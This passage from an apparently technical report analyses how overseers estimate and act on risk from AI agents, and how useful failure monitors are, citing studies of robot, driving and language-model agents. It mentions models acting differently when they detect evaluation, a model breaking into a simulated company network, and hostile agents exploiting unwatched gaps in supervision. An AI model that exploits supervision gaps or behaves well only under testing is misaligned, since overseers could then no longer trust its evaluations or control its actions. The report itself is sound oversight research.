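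With a limit of 0.1, the start of this test would be labeled not dangerous based on Sol's runs, but that label would be wrong for Astra. The gap of 23 percentage points between the models is unlikely to be due to chance unless there were very few runs. With 50 runs of each model, it would be about three standard errors.

These figures measure the risk for the models without their usual safeguards. The risk for the released system, in which classifiers can intervene, could be much lower. AISI mainly cautions that a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a simulation, so the rates may not hold outside the simulation.

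Part of the increase may also reflect greater ability to complete attacks. In another AISI simulation, where the assigned task was to break into a company network, Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that weren't cut short, and Sol never did. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended.

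OpenAI's own tests point in the opposite direction. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The two results measure different things, and OpenAI warns that models may recognise when they are being evaluated. But both results could be right, because replacing a model can lower the risk in ordinary coding tasks and raise it in security tests. In that case, the simple model g(x)h(θ) fails, because under it a policy update multiplies the risk in every situation by the same factor. Correcting Sol's old labels by one overall factor would make some of them less accurate.

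AISI considers information from past incidents valuable for testing new models, much as Uesato and colleagues used the failures of earlier agents. It also warns that a full assessment must find failures no previous model has shown, and says it is an urgent open question how to find them.

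## Avoidable risk and when an alarm is worth raising

An overseer who can step in needs to know how likely harm is if the agent continues with its current policy (current-policy risk) and how likely it would still be if the agent did its best to avoid harm (minimum risk). Avoidable risk is current-policy risk minus minimum risk. It is never negative, because the minimum is taken over a set of policies that includes the current one.

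States fall into three groups based on their current-policy risk and minimum risk. If both are low, the state is safe under either assumption. If current-policy risk is high but minimum risk is low, the state is dangerous, but a different policy would probably avoid the harm. If both are close to 1, harm is almost certain under any policy.

| State and agent | Current-policy risk | Minimum risk | Avoidable risk | Kind |
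|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, always retreats | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | Safe either way |
| L, policy A | 0.112 | 0.02 | 0.092 | Dangerous but rescuable |
| L, always lunges | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.88 | Dangerous but rescuable |
| D, any policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | Lost |

Intervening helps only in a rescuable state. An alarm triggered by high risk under the current policy would also go off in D, where nobody can help. An alarm triggered by high minimum risk would go off in D but not for the agent that always lunges.

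Some states fit none of the three kinds. If current-policy risk is 0.9 and minimum risk is 0.5, the best recovery still fails half the time, but it would prevent harm in four runs out of ten, far more than on the ledge under policy A. The difference between the two risks is therefore a better guide than the category to whether an alarm is worth raising. But the difference is 0 in both safe and lost states, so it isn't enough to distinguish them, and an overseer may want to let the agent continue in a safe state but limit the damage in a lost one.

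Whether to step in also depends on how bad the harm is compared with the intervention. With policy A on the ledge, the best recovery is worthwhile only if the harm is more than about 11 times as bad as the intervention (1/0.092 ≈ 11).

### Where avoidable risk comes from

Avoidable risk is the sum of the harm done by each of the agent's choices. Let m(s) be the minimum risk of state s. The excess of an action is its risk under the best recovery minus the risk of the best action:

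e(s,a) = Q_min(s,a) − m(s)

Outside the harm set, Q_min(s,a) is the average of m over the possible next states, so each action raises the expected minimum risk by exactly its excess. Adding up N steps from a starting state s₀ gives

E[m(s_N)] = m(s₀) + E[e(s₀,a₀) + … + e(s_{N−1},a_{N−1})]

The final minimum risk m is 1 in runs that end in harm. If it is near zero in runs that avoid harm, the left side is the probability of harm, which is the current-policy risk. Subtracting m(s₀) from both sides then shows that avoidable risk equals the expected sum of the excesses.

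On the ledge, retreating has no excess and proceeding has an excess of 0.104 − 0.02 = 0.084. Policy A proceeds with probability 0.9 and makes 1/(1 − 0.18) ≈ 1.22 decisions there on average. The sum is 0.084 × 0.9 × 1.22 ≈ 0.092, which matches 0.112 − 0.02.

The condition about how runs end always holds over an unlimited horizon, because minimum risk can't exceed current-policy risk, which tends to zero in runs that never come to harm. The condition can fail if an engineer stops counting harm early. In D, no action has any excess, but only half the runs come to harm in the first step. Subtracting the unlimited minimum risk of 1 from the one-step risk of 0.5 gives an "avoidable risk" of −0.5. Using the same deadline for both risks fixes the error.

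The identity is a case of the performance difference lemma, which also gave the exact change in risk between policies B and C. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves the lemma for runs of fixed length and credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). The proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) sums the steps in the same way but applies a discount, so the value left over at the end of the run vanishes.

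The sum also helps an overseer decide when to step in. On open ground, policy A's avoidable risk is 0.112. Approaching the ledge contributes 0.02, and the agent's actions there contribute the other 0.092. An overseer who can control only one action would gain nothing by making the agent stay on open ground, since it would approach later anyway. Making it retreat once it reaches the ledge would remove the 0.092.

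### Trying other actions from saved states

Measuring avoidable risk requires knowing the outcomes of actions the agent didn't take. Ordinary records don't contain those outcomes, but a simulator can return to the same state and run a different action.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this in *RESCUE* with two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. They saved the full state of the robot and its policy every 8 or 10 steps, then restored the saved states and tried both letting the policy continue and running a fixed script in which the arm froze, let go of anything it was gripping and drew back before the policy resumed. "Harm" in this study means not finishing the task within 220 steps.

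They call a state recoverable if the better of two responses has at least a 0.5 chance of success in the time left. In this report's terms, the state's minimum risk must be at most 0.5, with the minimum taken over those two responses instead of all policies. They tried each response four times per state, or 16 times if the result was close to the limit, and used a deliberately low estimate of success so that a few lucky trials wouldn't make a state count as recoverable.

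The table shows how many failed runs had at least one recoverable state. The last two rows come from an easier set of tasks, on which the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its actions.

| Policy | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5 | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, noise 0.2 | 51 | 50 | 43 |
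| OpenVLA-OFT, noise 0.3 | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 34 failures had a recoverable state under one response or the other, so in 20 of them only the script offered an even chance of recovery. The other 32 had no recoverable state under either response, though a better recovery routine might have saved some of them. With the weakened policy, the script did worse than continuing.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then checked when four kinds of monitor raised the alarm. One counts the steps since the arm last moved noticeably, and another measures how jerky its commands are. A third samples several actions from the policy and measures how much they differ. The last is a neural network that takes the policy's internal representations as input.

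When continuing was the only available response, each monitor raised its alarm too late in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a recoverable state. This is weaker evidence against the monitors than it seems, because in the OpenVLA-OFT tests, where the last recoverable state came at a median of step 44, an alarm at a random moment would also have been late about 73% of the time. With the script available, the median moved to step 64, but the monitor that counts steps without progress still raised its alarms at step 133 on average in failed runs.

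### The price of a false alarm

An alarm can also save time by stopping a run that is bound to fail. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate whether it is worth stopping at every alarm, resetting the robot and trying again. They assign a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to the time a typical successful run takes.

OpenVLA-OFT fails in 13.7% of runs, or 0.159 failures for every success. The monitor that counts steps without progress catches 88% of the failures and saves 87 steps in each, worth about 0.09 resets. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so time is all that an early stop can save. A false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, because it throws away a run that would have succeeded. The monitor therefore breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

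0.159 × 0.88 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1%

The detector's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, which added 0.08 resets per completed task. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than about 3% of successful runs.

No monitor was clearly better than never intervening for either of the unweakened policies. Replacing the reset with the recovery script cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13 but didn't change that result. The monitors still did better on standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. This is partly because every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counts steps can perfectly separate failures from successes once the runs are over.

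This result depends heavily on the assumption that a failure only takes up time and requires a reset. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and stopping at the alarm prevented that damage, the same calculation would give a break-even rate of about 11%, and the monitor with a 7.25% rate would be worth using. A monitor is also more useful when the policy fails more often. On the weakened policy, the neural-network monitor did better than never intervening in three of six tests.

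### Returning to the original policy's safe region

An intervention can bring the agent back to a state that its usual policy can handle and then return control to that policy, without managing the rest of the run. Guan and Li (2026) build a method around this idea in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*.

A state outside the original policy's feasible region is recoverable if an edited version of the policy can bring the car back into it, without harm on the way, in a finite number of steps. A score G identifies these states:

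- G(s) = 1 if s is in the feasible region
- G(s) = 0 if s is in the harm set
- G(s) = β × max over a of G(s′) otherwise

The action determines s′ exactly, and β is a discount below 1. G is β to the power T if the fastest safe return takes T steps, and 0 if there is no safe return.

The car is again travelling at 20 m/s. The original policy brakes at 4 m/s², the edited one can brake at 8 m/s², and each step lasts a second. From 40 metres, one step of hard braking is enough for the original policy to then stop in time, so G = β. From 30 metres, it takes two steps. The car is then 6 metres from the obstacle at 4 m/s, and the original policy can stop it in 2 metres, so G = β². From closer than 25 metres, G is 0.

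One neural network estimates whether the original policy is safe from the current state, and another estimates G. The original policy stays fixed. A learned correction switches on when the safety estimate falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and off when the safety estimate rises above 0.9.

Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 simulated city-driving scenarios. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which retrained the whole policy on the same data:

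| | Original | Edited | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios repaired, of 244 | – | 117 | 111 |
| Safe scenarios kept safe, of 1,464 | 1,464 | 1,451 | 871 |
| Unsafe scenarios in total | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The reported 48% reduction in safety incidents counts only the repaired scenarios. The reduction is 43% when the 13 scenarios that became unsafe are included. Retraining repaired almost as many scenarios but made 593 others unsafe, which is strong evidence for leaving the policy unchanged where it already works.

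The correction switched on in about 202 of the 244 unsafe scenarios and prevented a failure in 58% of those. It also switched on in about 85 scenarios that would have been safe without it. The car drives exactly as before while the correction is off, so the 13 new failures presumably came from these 85 scenarios. If so, about 15% of the needless interventions caused a failure.

The method's goal is to return the car to the original policy's feasible region, which is narrower than minimising risk. In a simple highway example, some states on an entry ramp had a safe policy available but no way back to that region. Avoidable risk in those states is 1, yet the method isn't designed to help. Its safety guarantee also assumes predictable outcomes, exact scores and disturbances that never push the car beyond the recoverable states. The trained safety network learned from runs of limited length,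 so it can't detect harm that takes longer to occur.

### Correct forecasts that don't help

Avoidable risk is an upper limit on what an intervention can achieve, because it assumes the best recovery. If the overseer can only make the agent freeze on the ledge, the risk under policy A falls by 0.062 instead of 0.092. A real intervention can even increase the risk. If the overseer uses a remote control that makes the agent retreat three times in four and lunge otherwise, the risk rises from 0.112 to 0.24.

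Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measure the value of an available intervention as its expected utility minus the expected utility of letting the agent continue. They replayed language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and tried every available response from the same states. Where the predicted chance of failure was above 0.7, handing over to an expert was the best response in 46% of states and quitting was the best in 48%. Better calibration can't separate these cases, because it changes the predictions without changing their order.

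Changing the training labels did help. With everything else fixed, a monitor trained to predict failure lost 0.51 units of utility compared with the best response, and one trained to predict the utility of handing over lost 0.09. The loss was 0.15 for a monitor trained on the difference in utility between handing over and continuing, and 0.07 for one trained on both utilities. Training on the difference alone did worse because the difference can't show when to quit.

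The expert in those tests always knew what to do. Zhang and colleagues also tested a real handover, to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 300 new tasks. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over in 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%, compared with 48% and 37% for the failure alarm. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help was having the same model check its own answer.

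For coding agents, the usual response to an alarm is to start again. This helps if the run went badly by chance, but not if the task is too hard for the model. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, give the example of a model that solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, where half the tasks are hard. A monitor that recognises hard tasks predicts failure well, but retrying the tasks it flags works only 10% of the time. It misses the failures on easy tasks, 90% of which a retry would fix.

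Real monitors had a similar weakness. Shi and Assunção trained several to read the steps taken by seven models on software problems. The monitors rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 62% of the time. A score that ignored the run and used only how often other models failed the same problem did so 92% of the time. Once the researchers accounted for the problem and the model, reading the run added nothing measurable.

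An alarm can save tokens even when a run can no longer succeed. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a system that stops and restarts unpromising coding runs used 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens at a 5% false-alarm rate. But Shi and Assunção note that restarting raised the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

False alarms can do more harm than correct ones prevent. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that ranked failed runs above successful ones 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, this cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while GLM-4.7 lost at most four percentage points.

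Let p be the agent's failure rate without interventions, r the share of failures that interventions rescue and d the share of successes that they ruin. The success rate changes by pr − (1 − p)d, so interventions help only if

p > d/(r + d)

In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%, which put the threshold at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, above the threshold, so the rule predicted a benefit. The best statistically significant gain in the full test was 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect failure prediction would add only 4 to 8 points, because the agents handle corrections in the middle of a task badly.

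Other interventions do better. *RoboRecover* (2026) tested how well robots recover from disturbed states, using a monitor to decide when to intervene. The success rate was 77.0% when the robot returned to an earlier state and 75.5% when it applied a short learned correction. Each intervention succeeded more often with the monitor than without it.

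## Arguments for choosing one policy over another

An overseer can compare current-policy risk with minimum risk, but a label or published score is a single number, so whoever produces it has to pick one continuation policy. The arguments for assuming the current policy, the best recovery or the worst case rest on different ideas of what a risk estimate is for.

### Predicting what will happen

The argument for the current policy has three premises:

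1. A risk estimate is a prediction of how often harm will follow from a state.
2. How often harm follows depends on what the agent does from there.
3. The best guide to what the agent will do is its current policy.

If these are true, the estimate should assume the current policy. Counting outcomes can also check this estimate, but it can check an estimate of minimum risk only if some agent takes the best actions.

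Medical statisticians have the same problem, with later treatment in place of later actions. van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, argue that a patient's risk is ambiguous until somebody says what treatment the patient will get after the prediction. They studied 2,045 Dutch patients who were starting dialysis for kidney failure, 749 of whom later received a transplant. For a 50-year-old whose blood is filtered by a machine, they estimated these ten-year figures:

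| Outcome within ten years | Probability |
|---|---|
| Death, if nobody received transplants | 59–62% |
| Death, with transplants allocated as in recent years | 43% |
| Death before receiving a transplant | 34% |
| Survival without a transplant | 5% |

The range in the top row comes from four ways of estimating the same quantity. The model uses only age and type of dialysis, and van Geloven and colleagues don't intend it for use with patients. The 43% figure corresponds to current-policy risk, where the policy is how doctors allocate kidneys.

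It is often unclear which policy a published risk model assumes. Of 16 models that predict deaths on dialysis, five used a method that estimates risk without transplants, but the papers didn't explain what this meant for the result. Three counted deaths after transplantation, three left out patients who received transplants, and the other five were published without a description of how transplants were handled.

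The strongest objection to assuming the current policy is that behaviour changes. Retraining can change it, as the updates to policies B and C did, and an agent may act differently in use than in tests. Acting on the estimate can also change the outcome, an effect van Geloven and colleagues call the prediction paradox.

Suppose an overseer makes the agent retreat from the ledge whenever an engineer publishes a risk estimate above 0.1, and otherwise lets it follow policy A. No published estimate can then be correct. Any estimate above 0.1 makes the agent retreat, which reduces the risk to 0.02, while any other estimate lets it follow policy A, which has a risk of 0.112.

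The reply is to state the condition along with the estimate, since "0.112 if nobody steps in" stays true whatever the overseer does. Drug trials already do this. *Interpreting the Estimand Framework From a Causal Inference Perspective* (Zeng, 2026) describes a 2019 framework, now widely used in the pharmaceutical industry, that offers researchers five strategies for handling events such as a change of treatment partway through a trial.

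A conditional forecast can be hard to estimate, though. Van Geloven and colleagues need three assumptions to estimate the risk without treatment from records in which some patients were treated. The records must include everything that influenced both the treatment decisions and the outcomes. A patient who goes untreated must have the same risk in the real world as in a world without the treatment. And some patients of every kind must have gone untreated.

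An engineer can often meet the requirement for complete records more easily than a hospital can, by logging every input to the policy and the overseer. But if the overseer always steps in at the ledge, no run shows what would have happened without the intervention.

Readers can also mistake a forecast under one policy for a forecast under another. QRISK3 is a score for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Its developers used data on people who weren't taking statins at the start and ignored whether they started taking them later. A doctor who reads the score as the risk without statins will underestimate that risk and may treat too few people. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, point out that anyone who uses such a score to decide whom to treat implicitly reads it as the risk without treatment.

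The same mistake is possible on the ledge. If an overseer takes over in half of policy A's visits and makes the agent retreat, the recorded risk is 0.066. This is below the limit of 0.1, so a manager might decide that the ledge doesn't need an overseer, even though the risk without one is 0.112.

### Asking whether harm can still be prevented

The case for the best recovery begins with what people want to do with the estimate:

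1. People estimate risk in order to prevent harm.
2. They can't prevent harm that would follow under every policy.
3. Minimum risk is the part of the risk that no policy can remove.

A forecast of harm doesn't show whether the harm can be prevented. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a medical review, notes that most available models predict how patients will do under the care they already receive. A high predicted risk therefore doesn't establish that a particular therapy would help.

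The best recovery may be one that nobody can carry out, so the minimum should be taken over only the policies that somebody can carry out. If the overseer can let policy A continue or make the agent freeze, the lowest achievable risk on the ledge is 0.05. If the overseer can do nothing, policy A is the only policy left, and the lowest risk is the current-policy risk of 0.112. The prediction and prevention arguments therefore take opposite extremes on which policies to count as available.

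The right policy to assume depends on who will use the estimate. A recovery that engineers could train by next month is available to the designer of the next version, but not to an overseer with two seconds to act. The lowest risk an overseer can achieve also depends on the overseer's equipment, so a state's label may be right at one site and wrong at another.

### Refusing to trust an agent nobody understands

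The worst-case argument starts from ignorance about the agent:

1. Nobody knows what the agent will do in every situation that matters.
2. Without that knowledge, a risk estimate shouldn't depend on the agent behaving well.
3. Maximum risk is the only estimate that never depends on it.

If the assumed policy is adversarial, almost every state counts as dangerous, including open ground. The proposed remedy is to limit the adversary to a few hostile actions.

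But setting a limit means making a claim about the agent, and the argument's starting premise was that nobody knows enough to make such claims. The reply works best when the limit doesn't depend on the agent behaving well. If a person checks the agent after every action and can take over at once, one hostile action is a reasonable limit even for a malicious agent. If the person checks after every ten actions, the limit should be ten.

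It is also questionable to assume the worst policy just because the actual one is unknown. Suppose training could produce 100 equally likely policies, one of which always lunges on the ledge while the other 99 retreat. The risk is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.029 if chance decides which policy the agent gets, but 0.9 if someone who wants harm can choose it.

If an overseer watches 99 ledges out of 100, most accidental lunges will happen where the overseer can intervene, but a hostile agent that knows which ledge is unwatched will go there. Worst-case estimates are therefore appropriate when an agent is looking for gaps in supervision. If harmful behaviour arises by accident, its frequency matters more than its worst possible outcome.

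An engineer can aim for a low maximum risk without believing that the agent is hostile. If the maximum is low, the risk is low whatever the agent does, so nobody has to predict its behaviour. This guarantee is impossible on the ledge as long as the agent can lunge.

### Averaging over future policies

One compromise is to give each policy the agent might have a probability and average the risks. If an engineer gives A a weight of 0.7, B a weight of 0.2 and C a weight of 0.1, the risk on the ledge is

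0.7 × 0.112 + 0.2 × 0.067 + 0.1 × 0.310 ≈ 0.123

*Be Considerate (2021)* uses a similar idea for an agent that considers how its actions will affect others who act later. It represents what those others might do as a probability distribution over value functions, which give the reward they can expect from each state. A variant uses a distribution over options, which are skills each consisting of a set of starting states, a policy and a rule for when to stop.

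If the release plan assigns 70% of visits to version A, then version A's weight is 70%. An engineer can also estimate weights by training the agent many times with different random seeds and counting the policies that result, or by looking at how past updates changed its behaviour. Neither method covers a kind of policy that has never appeared, so any weight on such a policy has to come from judgement.

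Policies with small weights can greatly affect the average. Policy C has a tenth of the weight but contributes a quarter of the average. Moving 0.05 of the weight from A to an agent that always lunges would raise the average from 0.123 to 0.162, and few engineers could justify giving a policy they have never seen a weight of 0.05 rather than 0, or the reverse.

The average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Suppose a developer releases a thousand copies of one agent, and each visits the ledge once. All the copies share the same policy, so the expected number of harms is 112 under A, 67 under B or 310 under C. An emergency service that prepared for the average of 123 would usually have enough capacity, but would be overwhelmed if the policy turned out to be C. Reporting the range from 0.067 to 0.310 along with the average would alert the service to that risk.

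The weights should change as evidence arrives. Only C ever lunges, so if an overseer sees the agent lunge once and survive, the estimate for its next visit to such a ledge should be 0.310.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have a similar dispute about people. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, and he is able to do both. But if he accepts, he will put the review off and never write it, which is the worst outcome. Declining is second best. The dispute is about whether he should accept.

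The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith. Actualists say the professor should decline, because they judge each option by what he would do after choosing it. Possibilists judge it by what he could do, so they say he should accept, since accepting is part of the best course of action open to him.

Judging an option by what would happen resembles using current-policy risk, and judging it by what could happen resembles using minimum risk. Suppose an engineer must decide whether to open a gate to the ledge for an agent with policy A, and the risk limit is 0.1. The current-policy risk there is 0.112, so an engineer using that measure would keep the gate shut. The minimum risk is 0.02, so an engineer using that measure would open it. This is only an analogy, because the philosophers are discussing what people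 ought to do, not how likely a machine is to cause harm.

Possibilism can recommend a step that leads to the worst outcome. If the professor accepts because he could write the review, but then doesn't, the book goes unreviewed. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a conditional duty to decline if he isn't going to write. Similarly, an engineer can report both figures, 0.02 if the agent retreats and 0.112 if it continues with policy A.

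Critics say actualism excuses people too easily, because the professor escapes a duty through his own laziness. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could kill nobody on either day. Actualism seems to imply that he should kill one today. An engineer who looks only at current-policy risk could make a milder version of this mistake by fencing off the ledge but not correcting a careless policy.

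The two sides agree more about advice. If a friend knows that the professor won't write the review, possibilists can accept that the friend should tell him to decline, because the friend can't make him write and this is the best the friend can do. An overseer who can't change the agent's policy is in the same position. The overseer controls only the gate, and what follows from opening it depends on what the agent will actually do. The overseer should therefore use the forecast when deciding whether to open the gate, whichever side is right about the professor.

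#### What he can now ensure

Securitism is a view between the two that considers only what the professor can now ensure. He should accept if deciding today to accept and write would make him write, and decline if he would put off writing whatever he decides today. Critics object that this view still lets people escape duties through bad character, and that it sometimes requires terrible acts.

On open ground, the corresponding question is whether anyone can fix the agent's next action in advance. If an engineer can program the agent to approach and then retreat, the relevant risk is 0.02. If policy A will choose the action on the ledge regardless of the plan, the risk is 0.112. Securitism is close to taking the minimum risk over available policies, but it counts only policies that somebody can commit to now.

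Smith also uses an example to warn against holding too much fixed. A driver in a tunnel, behind a slow truck, is about to change lanes illegally without accelerating. Accelerating would disrupt traffic less, given that she will change lanes, and staying in her lane would be better, given that she won't accelerate. If she follows both pieces of advice, she accelerates into the truck. Smith's solution is to judge complete combinations of simultaneous actions. An engineer could cause the same crash by using separate critics for steering and acceleration, if each critic's estimates were based on the current policy for the other control.

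Most of this debate assumes that there is a definite fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* offers another middle view for people who think that freedom requires an open future. On this view, the choice can depend on how likely he is to write the review. If a written review is worth 1, declining 0.6 and a missing review 0, accepting has the higher expected value only if the chance that he writes it is above 0.6. A possibilist would still tell him to accept at a chance of 0.1, as long as he could write it.

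According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not reached a consensus on any of these views.

### Choosing a policy for each use

Jackson and Pargetter don't think that one set of options is right for every purpose. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute (2009)*, they say that which options to compare "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to". Their view gives the professor a duty to decline and a duty to accept and write, which he seems unable to fulfil together. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations (2009)* quotes their answer that he can still do everything he ought to. If he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write, so he would no longer have a duty to decline.

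The best policy to assume depends on how the risk estimate will be used. Someone certifying an agent before release can't observe how it will behave in every later situation, so the risk under the worst policy within a stated limit is a better test than the agent's behaviour so far. The developer of a monitor for many agents needs labels that stay valid when the agents are retrained. Minimum risk, which assumes the safest possible policy, provides such labels. But a monitor trained on them assesses only the state, so its user must also forecast how the particular agent will behave before deciding whether to step in.

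| Use | Policy to assume | Supporting argument | Error if another policy is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting harm | Current policy, including any filter or overseer | Prediction | For policy A on L, the best recovery gives 0.02 and the worst case 0.9, but the actual rate is 0.112 |
| Interrupting an agent | Current policy, compared with the best recovery the overseer can carry out | Prediction and prevention | The current policy alone raises alarms in D, where nobody can help; the best recovery alone misses an agent that always lunges |
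| Filtering exploration | The fallback that will take over after the action | Prevention, limited to available policies | The current policy blocks actions that the fallback could make safe; an ideal recovery allows actions that the real fallback can't rescue |
| Certifying before release | The worst policy within a stated limit | Distrust | The current policy passes an agent that behaves well only in tests; an unlimited worst case rejects any agent that can reach L |
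| Labelling data for a reusable monitor | Best recovery | Prevention | Current-policy labels go out of date, as L's does when A becomes B; the worst case gives O, L and D the same label |
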